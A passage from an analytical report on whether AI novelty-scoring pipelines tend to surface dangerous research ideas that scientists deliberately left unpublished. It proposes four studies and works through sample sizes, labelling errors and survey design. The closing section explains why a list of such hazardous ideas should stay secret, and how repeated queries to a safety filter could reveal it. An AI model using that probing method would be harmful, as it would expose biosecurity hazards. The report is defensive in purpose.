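| Threshold | Base rate needed without a filter | Base rate needed with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean novelty score rises by 1 point out of 100 | 4% | 4% (the filter acts after scoring) |
| Deliberate gaps make up 1% of selected ideas | 0.1% | 1% |
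| A pipeline pursuing 1,000 ideas a year has a 1% yearly chance of pursuing a deliberate gap | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 105,000 |

So a base rate of 0.04 per cent would be far too low to affect average scores and, with the filter, too low for deliberate gaps to make up 1 per cent of selections. Yet a pipeline pursuing 1,000 ideas a year would take up a deliberate gap about once every two and a half years. With the same filter but random selection, it would do so about once every 24 years. Whether that difference is tolerable depends on how much harm one such project could do, which the formulas don't include.

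### Four studies that could settle more of it

Four kinds of study could narrow the range for the base rate and the enrichment factor.

| Study | Result favouring the view that deliberate gaps are rare and easily filtered | Result favouring the view that they gather where novelty is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists label top-ranked and random ideas without knowing which is which | Both groups contain similar, very small shares of deliberate gaps | The top-ranked group contains several times the share |
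| Researchers remove papers from harmless fields and score the missing ideas | Holes in crowded areas score no higher than holes in thin ones | Holes in crowded areas reach the top ranks more often |
| Researchers score a field before, during and after a pause | Paused experiments and similar unpaused ones change by the same amount | Scores for paused experiments rise during the pause and fall afterwards |
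| Scientists report abandoned projects in confidence | Danger explains very few, or other teams soon published them | Danger explains a sizeable share, and the work remains unpublished |

### Labelling top-ranked and random ideas

The most direct study would have a pipeline generate and score ideas in several fields. The organisers would draw one sample from the top ranks and another at random from the whole batch, then mix the two and hide the scores. Specialists would remove ideas already published, then say whether people had avoided each remaining idea because of danger, neglected it for some other reason, or left it alone for reasons the specialists didn't know. The ratio of deliberate to ordinary gaps in the top-ranked sample, divided by the same ratio in the random sample, would estimate k.

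The specialists might find no deliberate gaps in a random sample of n ideas. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, work out what such a result means for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a sample of 3,000 ideas contains no deliberate gaps, the upper limit on the base rate is about 0.1 per cent. Ruling out a base rate of 0.04 per cent would take about 7,500 ideas with no deliberate gaps. A larger sample would lower the limit further, but never to zero. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that proving a population free of an infection would require a perfect test of every member.

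If three specialists labelled each of 7,500 ideas, they would produce 22,500 ratings, slightly fewer than Bao and colleagues collected from scientists.

Comparing the two groups can take fewer ideas, depending on the base rate. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions. With a base rate of 1 per cent and an enrichment factor of 10, about 110 ideas in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With an enrichment factor of 2, each group would need about 2,400. At a base rate of 0.04 per cent and an enrichment factor of 10, each would need about 2,700, and the random group would probably contain only one deliberate gap.

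These numbers hold only if the ideas are independent, and a pipeline's ideas seldom are. Liu and colleagues, for example, had a model write their 3,000 ideas from 30 papers, 100 from each. Stevenson describes a correction for this, the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. If ρ were only 0.05, the design effect for these ideas would be 5.95, and 3,000 of them would carry as much information as about 500 independent ones. Finding no deliberate gaps would then put the upper limit near 0.6 per cent instead of 0.1. Generating a few ideas from each of many papers would give much more information for the same number of ideas.

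Deliberate gaps may also be concentrated in a few specialities, which a simple random sample could easily miss. The organisers could sample each field separately, take extra ideas from fields close to known hazards, and weight the results by field size. Stevenson notes that this kind of sampling gives more precise estimates when ideas differ more between fields than within them.

A study with few deliberate gaps could also report an impossible range for the enrichment factor. In one of Chao and colleagues' hypothetical examples, all 60 people exposed to a hazard fall ill, compared with 5 of 60 who were not exposed. The ratio of 12 is the highest possible, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.2 to 27.8. Chao and colleagues recommend checking intervals against the highest possible ratio and reporting absolute differences as well as ratios. The same enrichment factor of 10 adds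 about 0.4 percentage points to the deliberate share at a base rate of 0.04 per cent, but about 8 points at a base rate of 1 per cent.

### When the labels are wrong

Specialists may disagree about which ideas are dangerous. Greene and colleagues asked 18 experienced reviewers to assess up to four real projects from iGEM, a synthetic biology competition for students. Between 8 and 11 reviewers assessed each project. For some projects, their ratings covered four of the five possible levels of risk. Their estimates of how much current synthetic biology could count as dual-use research of concern ranged from 3 to 100 per cent.

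A small panel can miss such disagreement by chance. Two of the eight reviewers who answered the question about one project wanted to stop it. Greene and colleagues calculate that, if those eight were typical, a random panel of five would have a 24 per cent chance of including nobody who wanted to stop the project.

The study may overstate the problem, because the projects were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous and the reviewers worked alone. But labelling a gap is harder than rating a project, because a specialist has to judge both whether the work would be dangerous and whether that danger is why nobody has published it. Researchers who avoided the subject would know why they did, but they may not be on the panel.

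Mistaken labels matter most when deliberate gaps are rare. Suppose the specialists recognise 80 per cent of deliberate gaps (their sensitivity) and correctly label 99 per cent of other ideas (their specificity). With a base rate of 0.04 per cent, they would apply the deliberate label to about 1.03 per cent of random ideas, nearly all of them by mistake. If deliberate gaps were ten times as common among top-ranked ideas (an enrichment factor of 10), they would apply the label to about 1.32 per cent of those ideas, so the measured ratio would be less than 1.3.

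If the error rates are known, a formula can correct the result. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it as follows:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the top-ranked ideas, this formula recovers the true share of 0.4 per cent. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that it often gives negative answers and treats the error rates as exact, although researchers have to estimate them. If the specialists' specificity were 99.5 per cent instead of 99, the same observed share of 1.31 per cent would imply a true share of 1 per cent. A study would therefore need a very precise estimate of how often its labellers are wrong.

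The same errors make a count of zero unlikely. With a specificity of 99 per cent, specialists would wrongly label about 30 of 3,000 ordinary ideas as deliberate gaps. Disease surveys allow for this by setting a maximum number of positive results. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates that a survey of 500 people could find up to 14 positive tests for a tapeworm infection and still support a prevalence below 1 per cent. If researchers overestimate the test's specificity, they will mistake false positives for real cases.

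A count of zero is also weaker evidence if specialists miss some deliberate gaps. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, which planned a coronavirus survey of England, assumed that a swab would detect only 65 per cent of infections and raised its upper limits to allow for the missed cases. If specialists recognised 65 per cent of deliberate gaps, ruling out a base rate of 0.04 per cent would take about 11,500 ideas instead of 7,500.

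A second panel could recheck every idea that the first labelled as a deliberate gap. If the two panels made mistakes independently, at the error rates in the earlier example, the ratio between the groups would be about 7 based on the labels they agreed on, much closer to the true ratio of 10. However, both panels would correctly label only 64 per cent of deliberate gaps. Real panels would probably share some mistakes, especially about subjects with alarming names.

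### Making holes in harmless fields

Removing published papers from harmless fields is the safest way to study the enrichment factor, because the researchers know why each gap exists and none of the ideas is dangerous. Liu and colleagues used source removal to test whether checks recognise existing work. To compare gaps by location, researchers in the new study would remove similar numbers of papers from crowded and sparse areas, turn the removed papers into proposals, and record how often proposals from each type of area reached the top of the ranking.

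Relative Neighbor Density would require much larger pools than those in the audit's source-removal test, which held at most 20 papers. Liu and Zhai's pools of one to two thousand papers would be more suitable.

Removing one paper may not leave much of a gap. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a reviewer had named an earlier paper as undermining a submission's novelty. Adding the named paper to the pool lowered a simple distance score in only 25 per cent of cases and left it unchanged in the rest. That score uses only the nearest paper, and the named paper was typically the eighth nearest. Researchers would therefore need to remove all the papers reporting a type of experiment. They should also remove later papers that depend on the missing results, since nobody could have written them without those results.

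Many different holes could also tie at Relative Neighbor Density's maximum of 100, so a study should record the raw distances as well.

If 1 per cent of holes in thin areas and 5 per cent of holes in crowded ones reached the top ranks, researchers would need about 285 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1 and 2 per cent, the number needed would rise to about 2,300 of each. Holes from the same field resemble one another, so the researchers would again need to allow for a design effect.

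This study would estimate only how a check treats holes of different shapes. A large difference would increase the enrichment factor for deliberate gaps only if real ones tend to lie in crowded areas, and artificial holes can't show whether they do. If there were no difference, or it were reversed, the main mechanical reason to expect high scores from Relative Neighbor Density would disappear.

### Scoring a field through a pause

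Because a research pause has a known start and end, researchers could use one to test how a real deliberate gap affects novelty scores. They could rebuild the literature as it stood at several dates and score the same set of proposals against each version. Some proposals would describe experiments covered by the pause, and the rest would describe similar work outside it. Comparing the two groups would help separate the pause's effect from other causes of changing scores, such as growth in the field.

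Past research pauses are difficult to use as tests. Both of the disputed H5N1 papers came out during the voluntary pause on that research, so novelty scores for their central experiments should have fallen even though the work had stopped. The US funding pause of 2014 to 2017 lasted longer but halted only 21 projects. Researchers could write 20 proposals for each project, but proposals for the same project would be correlated. If that correlation (ρ) were 0.5, the 420 proposals would provide about as much information as 40 independent ones, enough to detect a rise in scores only if it affected roughly seven in ten proposals.

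Novelty checks also respond only weakly to the age of the earlier papers. Liu and Zhai divided each pool of earlier papers into four periods and compared scores between adjacent periods. A paper should look more novel against older work, but Relative Neighbor Density gave the expected order in only 59 per cent of cases for the two oldest periods and 52 per cent for the two newest. Ignoring ties, it takes about 240 independent proposals to distinguish 59 per cent from chance, and about 4,900 to distinguish 52 per cent.

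A language-model judge would add another problem, because its training data may include papers published after the test date. No capable language model has training data that stops in 2014, so a study of that pause would have to rely on distance-based checks. Even the embeddings used in those checks may come from models trained on later papers.

The US funding ban of July 2026 allows a better study design. Researchers could save scores for a set of proposals now, then rescore them each year with the same models against the growing literature. They would have to exclude projects that the policy stops only because of their location, and track work funded from other sources.

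### Asking about abandoned projects

The main weakness of the 2007 survey for this purpose is that it counted people instead of projects. A new confidential survey could fix this by asking scientists how many feasible projects they had abandoned in the past five years, and how many they had dropped because of danger, money, lack of interest, missing tools, politics or regulations. It would also ask whether another team had since published the work. Respondents would name only a broad field, without describing the experiment.

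Among abandoned projects that are still unpublished, the share dropped because of danger would be a rough estimate of the base rate among ideas that scientists consider plausible. The estimate would exclude ideas nobody has thought of, which can't be deliberate gaps, so the true base rate for a pipeline's proposals could be lower. The same project might also be counted more than once if several scientists report it.

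Estimating a share of about 1 per cent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 independent projects, and estimating it to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500. Projects reported by the same person are unlikely to be independent. If each respondent reported three, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 between them, the half-point estimate would need about 2,400 projects from 800 people. At the 2007 survey's completion rate, the organisers would have to invite about 5,000 scientists.

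Non-response could undo this precision. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. This is fairly strong evidence that burglaries are rare if 99 per cent of residents answered, but much weaker evidence if 10 per cent did. Scientists who abandoned the most dangerous projects may be the least willing to reply, or concern about misuse may make them more willing than their colleagues. Following up a random sample of those who didn't respond would help show which is more common.

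Stronger protection for respondents would require a larger sample. For example, each respondent could toss a coin in private, answer yes on heads whatever the truth, and answer honestly on tails. Nobody could then tell what an individual yes meant, but the organisers could still estimate the overall share. If the true share were 1 per cent, this method would multiply the required sample by about 100.

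### Why nobody should publish the list

The labelling study's list of deliberate gaps would be dangerous, because it would contain ideas that a pipeline had rated highly and specialists had recognised as hazardous. Most people looking for a way to cause harm would not otherwise know which unpublished experiments experts fear. The list would be worse than a random set of hazardous ideas because it would favour experiments that specialists expect to work.

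With a base rate of 1 per cent and an enrichment factor of 10, a file of 1,000 top-ranked ideas would contain about 92 deliberate gaps, even before anyone labelled them. The organisers should therefore protect the unlabelled file as well as the labelled one, and generate no more ideas than they need. They could start with general fields and examine a small sample from hazardous fields only if the first results were inconclusive.

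Publishing counts is much safer than publishing ideas, but counts can also reveal too much if the categories are narrow. Reporting three deliberate gaps in 12 ideas about one toxin would leave a knowledgeable reader with few possibilities to check, whereas reporting three in 4,000 biology ideas would reveal little. Official lists name broad categories largely because these cover experiments nobody has described yet, which also makes the lists useful to reviewers. The 2003 National Academies list, which Rappert quotes, names no particular pathogen or method.

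Keeping the examples secret would prevent other researchers from checking the labels and developers from using the examples to improve their filters. An independent team could relabel a sample under the same security rules and publish only how often the two teams agreed. Developers could use a testing service that measures a filter's recall without releasing the ideas.

A filter trained on the full list could still leak it. Someone with unlimited access could work out where the deliberate gaps lie by submitting thousands of slightly different proposals and recording which ones the filter blocked. Limits on repeated queries would slow this. Broader blocking rules would reveal less about each gap but would also block more harmless research around it.
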